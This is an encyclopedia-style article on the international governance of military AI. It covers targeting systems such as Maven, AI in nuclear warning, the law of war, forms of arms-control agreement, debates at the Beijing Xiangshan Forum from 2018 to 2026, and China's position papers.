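# International Governance of Military AI: Safety Standards, Confidence-Building and the Xiangshan Forum

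## What military AI is and how states agree on rules for weapons

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from many examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote in advance. The international governance of military AI is the set of laws, political pledges, technical requirements and diplomatic contacts that states use to try to limit the technology's dangers.

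International governance of military AI is recent. A formal expert group in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, China published a position paper on military uses of AI in 2021, and the United States launched its own declaration in 2023. In *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*, Feng (2026), of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, wrote that institutions lag far behind the technology. China, the United States and Europe are advancing their rules in parallel, according to Feng, while the United Nations has made little progress.

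### Three uses of military AI

A decision-support system is software that gives commanders assessments, target suggestions or plans but does not itself use force. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and other data and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

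Stanley also presented AI as a way to make decisions better, not just faster. There is less evidence that it makes them better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, although the timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase.

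An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A drone that a pilot steers into a vehicle would become an autonomous weapon if software chose the vehicle instead. This distinction makes battlefield reports hard to interpret. Feng counts drone swarms and robotic dogs among the AI weapons that armed forces have already tested in combat, but their use in combat does not show how far machines chose the targets. Governments are organizing for more autonomy. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command around the start of October 2026. Two months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing the command.

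The third area is nuclear command and control, which covers the people, procedures and systems used to warn of nuclear attacks and to order and launch nuclear weapons. The nearest-term uses of AI in this area are in warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that would estimate whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or spot a faulty sensor before its readings cause a false alarm.

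The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to submit proposals by September 24, 2026 for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It wanted AI tools that combine radar, satellite and intelligence data into one picture of space and missile threats, with a delay of at most five seconds and ideally two. The request covers warning, not launch orders, but a nuclear decision would begin with a missile warning.

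The extent of AI use in nuclear systems is uncertain. The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, citing the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that analysts believe AI's role is limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear systems continues. Because official positions were unclear, SIPRI (2026) relied on technical journals, press coverage and industry reports for a survey of China, India and the United States.

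### How such systems fail

A machine-learning system is most reliable in conditions that resemble its training data. A program trained on pictures of tanks in open desert can mislabel a scene that contains snow, smoke or a new type of civilian truck, and it will usually produce an answer anyway instead of signaling that the scene is unfamiliar. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nuclear warning is an extreme case because no one has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train a program on.

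Old data can do similar damage even when the software works as intended. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) attributes the strike to information in the targeting system that was probably outdated. Maven's exact role is still disputed. Palantir has since changed the software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

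An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Decoys and painted patterns can change what a camera registers, false radio signals can mislead a navigation system, and corrupted examples can enter the training data long before a war. Deliberate manipulation is worse than accident in that the enemy looks for the weak point in advance and exploits it when it chooses, possibly against every unit that runs the same model. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has said the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions. The DIU request provides a partial defense by requiring a confidence score and a record of where the data came from. These help an operator trace a suspicious output but do little against a deception that looks normal.

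The remaining weakness is in the operators, who may show automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily and overlook problems it has not flagged. In an example from the spring of 2026, an intelligence report wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war." *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) explains that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a report in the standard format, which the military circulated. Aircraft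 were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

People made every decision in that incident, and no autonomous weapon was involved. This complicates the many proposals that rely on human control, the requirement that people keep judgment and authority over the use of force. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same congressional commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Someone who has seconds to approve a recommendation, and no independent information about the target, has formal authority but little ability to use it.

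Defenders of human control usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not pass it on. Petrov had reasons to doubt the machine and the freedom to act on them. Both conditions matter, but states have not agreed on how to put them in writing. Diplomats speak of a human "in the loop," who must approve each action, or "on the loop," who supervises and can intervene. SIPRI finds that national positions on these terms remain unclear and that the lack of a shared understanding holds back common standards.

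### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to military AI as to any other means of fighting. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, including verifying that the target is military. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties most fully. China and Russia are parties to it, while the United States is not but accepts the basic principles as binding.

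Article 36 of that protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers examine the intended use and test results to assess whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They may then approve it, reject it or attach limits. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy.

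Each state reviews its own weapons, and none has to publish the result. AI complicates these reviews in two ways. If engineers retrain a program after the review, it may no longer behave like the one the lawyers approved. It is also debatable whether a decision-support system, which does not fire anything, is a weapon or a means of warfare.

A central dispute in the field is whether this body of law is enough. The United States and Russia have both argued in the Geneva talks that existing law, properly applied, covers autonomous weapons. They say that the duties bind commanders whatever tools they use, so a new device needs no new law, and that an early ban could block weapons that turn out to be more precise than older ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that acts as guardian of this law, disagrees. The ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective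 on military AI*, which appeared shortly before the Xiangshan Forum of October 2023, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, such as those controlled by machine learning, with specific restrictions on all others. The reasoning is that humanitarian law requires people to make the judgments, and if a machine selects the target, there may be no person weighing the civilian harm of that particular attack.

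The Minab strike partly supports each argument. The law already prohibited attacking a school that serves no military purpose and required feasible steps to verify the target, so the principles needed no addition. But those principles do not specify how old the data behind a strike may be, or how long a person must spend checking a machine's suggestion. Supporters of more specific rules want them mainly to settle such questions.

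### Forms of agreement

A binding treaty creates legal duties only for the states that ratify it. Its text determines whether anyone checks compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a standing inspectorate in The Hague, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none. After a serious breach, the other parties can protest, suspend their own obligations or go to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. They can also withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of fielding a missile that the treaty prohibited.

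Governments can agree on a non-binding declaration faster than on a binding treaty, because a declaration only records what they intend to do and usually needs no vote in parliament. No inspectors check compliance, and a state that ignores the declaration risks at most damage to its reputation. Supporters say declarations build habits and a shared vocabulary that may later lead to law. Skeptics reply that rivals learn little from a promise that a state can break without penalty. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control over nuclear use, through coordinated action or, ideally, a binding agreement.

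The same article suggests talks on automated "firebreaks," blocks inside command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Such a requirement belongs in a technical standard, a written and checkable rule for how engineers design, test, operate or shut down a system. A standard becomes binding only when a law, treaty or purchase contract refers to it. A test laboratory, regulator or buyer then checks the product, which loses its approval or its sale if it fails. Rival armed forces have no common buyer or regulator, so states would have to agree on how to check and enforce a standard. Even a single country may lack a common standard. Schuler notes that CNN found US military and intelligence bodies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

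Confidence-building measures require less of states. They lower the risk of misunderstanding through notifications, hotlines or rules of conduct, without removing any weapons. A state might commit to giving notice of an exercise or answering a call, and the other side checks compliance itself, because it notices at once when no notice arrives or no one picks up. The only penalties for a breach are lost trust and, often, suspension of the channel, which tends to happen in the crises it was meant for. These forms can also overlap, since a treaty may incorporate a technical standard and a hotline may rest on a legally binding agreement.

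### Who decides, and who is in the room

Under the consensus rule, a body adopts a decision if no participating state objects, even if some states do not actively support it. The rule reassures powerful states that others cannot outvote them on their own weapons, and it means that every major military power at least tolerates whatever passes. It also slows progress and weakens the wording of agreements. States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia have not joined either treaty.

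Diplomats also sort talks by who attends. Track 1 talks bring together officials who speak for their governments and can commit them. In Track 2 talks, scholars, retired officers and other outside experts meet without officials. They can test ideas that a government could not raise without seeming to concede something, but they cannot make commitments on its behalf. Track 1.5 talks mix the two groups, with officials often attending in a personal capacity. An idea that starts among experts may reach official talks years later or not at all. The informal tracks are especially important for military AI because much of the technical knowledge is in companies and universities.

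The venues below differ on all these points. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

| Venue | Founder | Members | Legal force | US, China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Xiangshan Forum | China Association for Military Science, 2006 | None; officials, officers and scholars attend by invitation | None | China hosts; the US and Russia have sent delegations |
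| REAIM summits | The Netherlands, with South Korea, 2023 | None; states attend, along with companies and experts | Non-binding documents | The US and China have attended; Russia has stayed outside |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | United States, 2023 | States that endorse it | Non-binding | The US launched it; China and Russia have not endorsed it |
| Group of Governmental Experts, Geneva | Parties to the CCW; first met in 2017 | Open to all CCW parties | Reports by consensus; a new protocol would bind the states that join it | All three |
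| UN General Assembly | UN Charter, 1945 | All UN member states | Recommendations, by majority vote | All three |
| UN Security Council | UN Charter, 1945 | Fifteen states | Can take binding decisions | All three, each with a veto |
| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments, 2026 | The US and China | Depends on what the two agree | The US and China only |

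## The Beijing Xiangshan Forum and its debates on military AI, 2006 to 2026

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is China's main defense conference. Chinese military research bodies host defense ministers, officers, diplomats and scholars from around the world for about three days of speeches, panels and private meetings. The forum is one of the few places where members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, discuss military AI in front of a foreign audience.

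### Origins, hosts and guests

The first forum opened on October 23, 2006, under the name of its organizer, the China Association for Military Science, which some English texts call the China Military Science Society. The association is academic in form but close to the armed forces. Li Fei, who presented the 2026 program on its behalf, is a senior colonel, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Upcoming Xiangshan Forum in Beijing to focus on advancing stability, security* (2026). A second host, the China Institute for International Strategic Studies, joined in 2015. A Taiwanese report, 愛傳媒's *北京香山論壇登場 《環球時報》社評* (2026), names that institute and the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences as the hosts of the 2026 forum.

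The forum took place every two years until 2014, when the organizers made it annual. But no full forum met between 2019 and 2023, a period that includes the pandemic, and the meeting of September 15–17, 2026 was the thirteenth in 20 years. The organizers added "Beijing" to the name in 2018.

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum began as a Track 2 meeting of think-tank scholars and became a Track 1.5 conference where ministers speak. China Military Online's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026) reports that participation grew from just over 10 countries to more than 100, though the organizers' latter figure also covers regions and international organizations. Attendance figures for single years are harder to compare. Security officials from 90 countries came in 2023, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023). *China defense minister calls for ‘negotiation’ to end Ukraine, Gaza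 wars* (2024) reports more than 500 delegates at the 2024 forum. The figure for 2026 was about 2,000, but it included scholars and observers.

The rank of the guests is a better sign than their number of how seriously governments take the forum. In 2026, more than 60 were ministers, military chiefs or above, according to a Chinese defense spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *Nearly 100 countries, regions, international organizations to attend upcoming Xiangshan Forum* (2026). Feng and Li's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (2026) reported that the defense ministers of Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore, Cambodia and Belarus took part in the plenary sessions, and that Russia, France and Saudi Arabia sent senior officials. North Korea's vice defense minister, Kim Kang-il, also attended, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

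Asian neighbors tend to send ministers, while Western governments usually send lower-ranking officials. In 2026 the United States sent Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia. Some observers read her presence as a sign of warmer military relations, because the 2025 American delegation had been more junior. 环球网's *香山论坛美方代表级别变化，释放什么信号？* (2026), an editorial from the Chinese state-run Global Times, was more cautious and noted that her rank was within past practice. Two years earlier, the Pentagon had sent a more senior official, Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense Michael Chase.

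### Three days of speeches, panels and private talks

The 2026 forum began on a Tuesday with about 200 experts and a series of "high-end interviews," conversations between a moderator and two or so guests. One interview was about the international governance of AI safety. China's defense minister, Dong Jun, formally opened the forum on Wednesday morning, and the first plenary sessions followed. The four plenaries covered international order and strategic stability, local conflicts, security in the Asia-Pacific, and the role of developing countries, and none had AI as its main subject.

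Military AI came up mostly in the smaller sessions. Eight of these ran at the same time on Wednesday afternoon, including one on the risks and control of military uses of emerging technologies, one on new challenges for arms control and one on security in space. Delegates interested in both AI and arms control had to choose between the first two.

The organizers also ran closed-door seminars, including on Ukraine and the Middle East. Li said the privacy would help people with different views speak frankly. AI was also on the closed agenda, according to *聚焦第十三届北京香山论坛｜推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障*, a commentary in the PLA's newspaper by 谢 (2026) of the Academy of Military Sciences. Outsiders cannot know whether a Chinese or American participant made a concrete offer on military AI in such a seminar.

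Ministers also meet one another outside the sessions. Dong held talks with his counterparts from Myanmar, Belarus, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, among others, and with the secretary-general of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). These are ordinary government meetings, in which officials can commit their governments.

The forum does not issue a negotiated text. Xinhua's outline of the 2026 program lists speeches, discussions, seminars and an anniversary roundtable, but no drafting session or communiqué for delegations to approve. Still, the organizers often speak of consensus, and the 2026 theme was "Build Consensus on Stability, Advance Security Governance Together." 谢 writes that participants at earlier forums reached a basic consensus that military AI must stay under human control and within international rules, but this is a commentator's summary of their speeches.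 The forum does not ask states to approve wording, as a body that decides by consensus would, so their silence does not amount to consent.

### Military AI at the forum from 2018 to 2025

The mood at the 2018 forum was partly enthusiastic. Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese state arms maker Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025 and that people would eventually disappear from the battlefield, according to Gregory Allen, an American analyst who attended.

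A year later Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, warned that a battlefield without people might be dangerous. She accepted that AI could make weapons more precise and that sending machines instead of soldiers could save lives, but she argued that losing fewer lives would also make war more acceptable and therefore easier to start. Huang reported her remarks for the South China Morning Post in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. Lora Saalman, then at the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, added that a race to develop AI weapons could destabilize the global order.

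Yao's argument assumes that fear of losing their own soldiers keeps governments from going to war. If so, AI removes that restraint only for the side that has the machines, while people on the other side still die. Delegates raised a related concern in 2019, that military AI was widening the gap between powerful states and the rest. Even if Yao is right, total deaths might not rise, since wars could become more frequent but less deadly. Neither she nor Saalman proposed a rule in the remarks that Huang quoted.

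In 2023 the ICRC presented a more specific proposal, its call to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, in terms adapted to its Chinese hosts. It pointed out that the proposal has a similar structure to China's position, which distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The ICRC encouraged Beijing to gather support for clear legal limits. It also described the suggestion that AI could direct decisions on the use of nuclear weapons as among the most worrying ideas. A few weeks earlier, its president and the UN secretary-general had jointly urged states to conclude negotiations on autonomous weapons by 2026.

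The Chinese and ICRC positions are less alike than they look, because their effect depends on which weapons each would prohibit. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable weapons, while a state that defines "unacceptable" narrowly could use the same two categories and ban almost nothing. Gilles Carbonnier, then the ICRC's vice-president, also appealed to the forum for a binding international mechanism to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. 谢 recalls the appeal without giving the year.

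In 2024, ongoing wars overshadowed military AI at the forum. Dong said in his speech that negotiation was the only solution to conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Gaza. The notable event for relations between the American and Chinese militaries took place on the sidelines, where Chase talked with Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice-president of the Academy of Military Sciences, according to Global Times' *PLA lieutenant general talks with Pentagon official during Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2024).

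AI came up again in 2025 at a seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare, which Li (2025) covered for the state newspaper China Daily in *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*. You Guangrong of the Academy of Military Sciences called for global collaboration in governing AI and observed that uncrewed and AI-powered equipment blurs the line between military and civilian uses. Ahmed Saeed, who heads a Pakistani institute for maritime affairs, said that nobody can stop technological innovation but that people can make it safe, though he did not say how. Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that developing countries lose influence over the agenda and standards of AI governance as the gap in capabilities grows.

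### The warnings and proposals of 2026

Dong's speech on September 16, 2026 was the most authoritative Chinese statement on AI at that year's forum. He warned of military misuse of emerging technologies and of risks that spread from one area to another. *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), from 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik, gives the longest account of this part of the speech. It reports that Dong asked countries to discuss holding security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and to strengthen "risk assessment, experience sharing and rule-making." *董军喊话防范新兴领域军事化滥用 加强安全对话与规则制定* (2026), a shorter account from the Chinese news portal 中华网, is slightly more forceful, saying that countries should actively hold such dialogues, not just discuss holding them.

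Either way, he did not set a date, name participants or say which rules he had in mind. AI was also not central to the speech. None of the six priorities that Feng and Li list from it concerns technology. The official summary, *第十三届北京香山论坛开幕* (梅, 2026), does not mention AI by name. It lists security governance in "emerging fields" fifth among six tasks on which the Chinese military offered to work with others. Foreign media gave AI more weight, and CNA put AI and space in its headline.

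Several foreign speakers were more worried than their host. Pakistan's defense secretary, Muhammad Ali, said technological advances were "compressing the strategic timeline." He said AI speeds up decisions, while false information can destroy public trust before a government can respond. Thailand's defense minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, said the pressing question was how to build an international order, not who would be the most powerful. The Reuters report *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) includes these remarks and also mentions concern among the representatives of Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos.

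Ali's point is the more specific of the two. Pakistan and India both have nuclear weapons and share a border, so either government might have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. If AI shortens that time further while false reports circulate, humans may control the decision only formally. Jürg Lauber, now vice-president of the ICRC, acknowledged that AI has benefits but told the forum that preserving human judgment becomes more urgent as weapons become more autonomous. He was speaking about the use of force in general, on which the ICRC has long asked for legal limits. Adul and Ali proposed no particular rule in the remarks Chu quotes.

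In the interview session on AI governance, Vladimir Norov considered a complete ban on military AI unrealistic. Norov is a former foreign minister of Uzbekistan and former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia. He was worried about drones that identify targets on their own and about AI "hallucinations" (confident outputs with no basis in fact), which could lead armed forces to misjudge one another. 中国网's *第十三届北京香山论坛｜与会人士呼吁凝聚共识，推动人工智能向善发展* (2026) reports that he proposed a system for sharing information about high-risk military AI. The system would be modeled on nuclear controls and would link governments, technology companies and research institutes.

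In the nuclear case, states that notify each other of missile launches know what a launch is, and others can detect an unannounced one. For a similar system to work for military AI, governments would first have to agree whether "high-risk" refers to a type of system, a particular use, or an accident that has already happened. They would also have to decide how much an armed force must reveal about a system that works partly because enemies do not understand it. Norov's proposal, as 中国网 reports it, leaves both questions open.

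Obaid Al Ketbi, a retired general and former assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted governments to set red lines for military AI, companies to take responsibility for keeping to them, and experts to verify compliance. He also wanted security audits of multinational AI companies that operate in conflict areas, and said the public should know who developed a technology, who is using it and for what purpose (Feng and Shen, 2026, *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*). The plan would reach the firms that build the software, but it would work less well for systems that armed forces develop themselves. Al Ketbi did not say which government could order an audit of a foreign company in a war zone.

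At the parallel sessions on Wednesday afternoon, Chinese specialists spoke candidly about the obstacles. Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms-control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, said that nuclear arms control has fairly mature treaties and verification methods, whereas technologies such as AI change quickly, have both civilian and military uses and involve many kinds of actors, so rules lag behind and compliance is hard to verify. 中国军网's *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道*, a report from the PLA's newspaper, also quotes Shang Shimin of the Academy of Military Sciences as saying that humanity was unconsciously giving up control over technology.

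### Giovannini's case for regulating behavior

Francesca Giovannini, who directs a project on nuclear policy at Harvard University, offered an answer to the problem Guo described. Xu (2026) interviewed her at the venue for *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum*, published by the state website China.org.cn. She said arms control used to be mostly about objects, such as missiles and nuclear warheads, which negotiators could count and agree to reduce. "But how do you trace AI?" she asked. She proposed "behavioral arms control," which would regulate what countries do with the technology rather than the technology itself, and suggested that a similar approach might work in space.

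The first half of the argument is strong. Inspectors can visit missiles and satellites can often see them, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy quickly. The same model might both sort spare parts and rank targets, so even a perfect inventory of a country's models would reveal little about the threat they pose, and a limit on their number would be almost meaningless.

Whether behavior is easier to check depends on the behavior. If two navies agree to keep their autonomous boats a certain distance from each other's warships, each crew can measure the distance and will know at once if the other side breaks the rule. If they promise that a person will approve every strike, compliance is much harder to check, because from the outside a missile that an officer approved looks exactly like one that software launched. The only evidence would be in the attacker's own records,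 which no armed force would readily open to a rival. Behavioral rules therefore suit encounters between forces much better than they suit human control inside a command system, the issue Lauber and Norov considered most important.

Giovannini did not list the behaviors she would regulate, so her proposal offers negotiators a direction but not yet a draft. David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, an American research institute, told Feng and Shen that arms control for AI was not yet possible and that the best course was for countries to talk about how they see the technology and what they do with it. The two positions are partly compatible, because governments that want to regulate behavior must first know which behavior worries the other side, and they can learn that only by talking. Giovannini and Santoro disagree on whether there is anything to negotiate now.

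### Calls for common rules

In the public accounts of these meetings, no speaker asked states to jointly draw up checkable safety standards for military AI. The calls were general, and the closest to this date from 2025 and 2026.

Chen's concern about "standards" in 2025 was that developing countries have little influence over those for AI governance as a whole. He did not propose a standard for weapons or command software. Dong's call for "rule-making" in 2026 has more political weight because it came from a defense minister, but it could refer to a treaty, a code of conduct or a technical standard. Zhao Weibin, a researcher at the forum's secretariat, explained "jointly" most explicitly. She said that all countries should work out the rules for emerging fields in consultation, with full regard for the concerns of developing countries, and that discriminatory or exclusive rules must never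 replace universally accepted ones. Her complaint that there is too much soft law and no hard law was about space and cyberspace, though other experts at the sessions thought it applied to new technologies generally.

Al Ketbi's audits come closest in substance to a joint standard, because auditors need criteria, and criteria that several governments accept would in effect be a joint standard. However, he did not propose any criteria, and his audits were for companies, not armed forces.

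The format partly explains the lack of detail. A minister with a short slot in a plenary has to cover several wars and a regional order, and nobody will edit the speech into a text afterward. Chinese speakers also want the real negotiations to take place elsewhere. Chen said in 2025 that China insists on a leading role for the United Nations in AI governance, and Xie calls the UN the main channel. China set out its official positions on military AI in its own papers, and Dong's few sentences were only a general invitation.

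### Critics, defenders and the Shangri-La Dialogue

Reuters has described the forum as a "tightly scripted Chinese rival" to the Shangri-La Dialogue, Asia's best-known defense conference, held annually in Singapore. The two events are similarly ambitious but have different organizers.

| | Beijing Xiangshan Forum | Shangri-La Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Research bodies close to the Chinese military | The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank based in London |
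| First held | 2006 | 2002 |
| Usual American presence | Mid-level Pentagon officials | Often the defense secretary |
| Usual Chinese presence | The defense minister gives the main speech | Varies; the defense minister came in 2024 but not in 2025 |
| Negotiated text | None | None |

Critics say the Chinese organizers use their control of the guest list and agenda to promote their own message. In *Kina otvara svoj sigurnosni forum* (2026), the Croatian outlet Advance.hr expected Beijing to use the 2026 meeting to promote a multipolar world in which Asian countries take a larger part in managing their own security. The coverage gives the critics some support. Chinese speakers on AI repeat official phrases such as "people-centered" and "AI for good." In Li's article on the 2025 seminar, Saeed describes China's forces as inherently non-aggressive, and an Armenian guest praises the country for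 not fighting wars abroad. Most accounts of the AI sessions come from Chinese state media, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement reflects the guests' views and how much reflects the editors' choice of quotations.

Yet a tight script does not explain everything people said at the forum. Yao warned that the technology her own armed forces were acquiring would make war easier. Guo admitted that verification was hard, although Chinese diplomats might have preferred a more hopeful tone. A state newspaper printed Santoro's doubt that AI arms control was possible at all. The guest list was also varied. Feng and Li saw Iranian and American representatives at the same discussion in a year when the two countries had been at war, and a Russian and a Ukrainian on the same panel.

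The forum's defenders point to this mix of guests and to the chance for smaller countries to speak. Wu Shicun, who chairs a Chinese research center on maritime affairs, told Feng and Shen that even the defense minister of a small developing country can speak there. Chu's report on the 2026 meeting supports his point, since the officials it quotes as concerned about AI came from Thailand, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos. Ravindra Singh Panwar, an Indian researcher, said that the forum suited discussions of new problems of this kind. His praise carries some weight because India is a rival of China, although it also appeared in the PLA's newspaper. But the chance to speak gives a small state only modest influence, because there is no text for its minister to add to or delay.

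The forum's defenders also cite contact between militaries as a benefit, but the dates suggest that the forum follows such contact more than it causes it. Chinese and American officers met in Hawaii in late May 2026 for working-level talks on safety at sea. Around the beginning of September, Yang Zhibin, who commands the PLA's Eastern Theater, held his first bilateral talks with Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific. Both meetings came before the forum. Global Times' *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026), the English version of the editorial about Carras, credits the recovery to the understanding between the two presidents. The Pentagon confirmed Carras's attendance but would not say whether she planned to meet Dong or other PLA officers, according to 愛傳媒. The conversation between He and Chase in 2024 was also of limited use,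 since it maintained contact that the governments had already chosen to restore.

No later agreement, draft text or standing channel on military AI can be publicly traced to the forum. The US–China AI dialogue of September 2026 revived an official channel that the two countries' leaders had agreed on in November 2023 and whose first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. Norov's notification system and Al Ketbi's audits may still find a sponsor, but both were suggested by retired officials.

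Smaller unofficial groups have produced more documents than the Xiangshan Forum. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side published research reports from the project, and the talks also led to three reports on AI terminology, a shared vocabulary that negotiators lack when they argue about human control. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization based in Switzerland, brought together Chinese, American and other experts, who drafted a code of conduct for AI in military systems over two years. None of these documents binds a government. But both sets of talks lasted at least two years and gave participants a document to work on, while the Xiangshan Forum gathers about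 2,000 people for three days without one.

This comparison may be a little unfair to the forum, since influence is not always documented. An officer might hear an idea in a closed seminar in Beijing and use it in a negotiation years later without remembering the source. But the same could be true of any large conference, including the one in Singapore, so this is a weak reason to credit Xiangshan in particular. The stronger argument for the forum is that it invites a wider range of countries. The Tsinghua–Brookings talks involve only two, so a Southeast Asian defense minister cannot take part.

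## The Chinese government's proposals for common rules on military AI

Since 2021 the Chinese government has set out its position on military AI in papers and speeches. It asks all states to use the technology with restraint, keep weapons under human control and negotiate common rules at the United Nations. It has proposed a ban only for a narrow class of autonomous weapons and would leave most other measures to each country.

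### The official texts, 2021 to 2026

Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted the first paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), to a CCW review conference in Geneva in December 2021. It was also the first proposal of its kind under the convention, Zhao (2021) reported in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*. The paper contains most of the phrases that Chinese diplomats still use. China asked states, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It wanted weapons under human control, with efforts to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. It also wanted states to restrict the military use of AI data, an idea missing from its later papers on the subject.

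China made its only specific proposal for a ban in a July 2022 working paper (China, 2022). The paper distinguishes between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons, and the ICRC compared its own proposal to this distinction at the 2023 Xiangshan Forum.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mainly about civilian AI. Its only sentence on armed forces calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude." The initiative also proposes that countries test AI systems according to their level of risk, and it supports UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. In April 2025, China applied the testing idea to armed forces in a submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025).

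*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper released by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, treats military AI as one of three "emerging fields," along with outer space and cyberspace. In it, China pledged not to engage in an AI arms race with any country. It also stressed the need for a quality control system and a mechanism for responding to risks, without describing either. China took a sharper tone toward rival rule-makers than before, writing that "discriminatory and exclusive" rules drawn up by blocs of countries cannot justify sanctions. Zhao Weibin also rejected such rules at the Xiangshan Forum in 2026.

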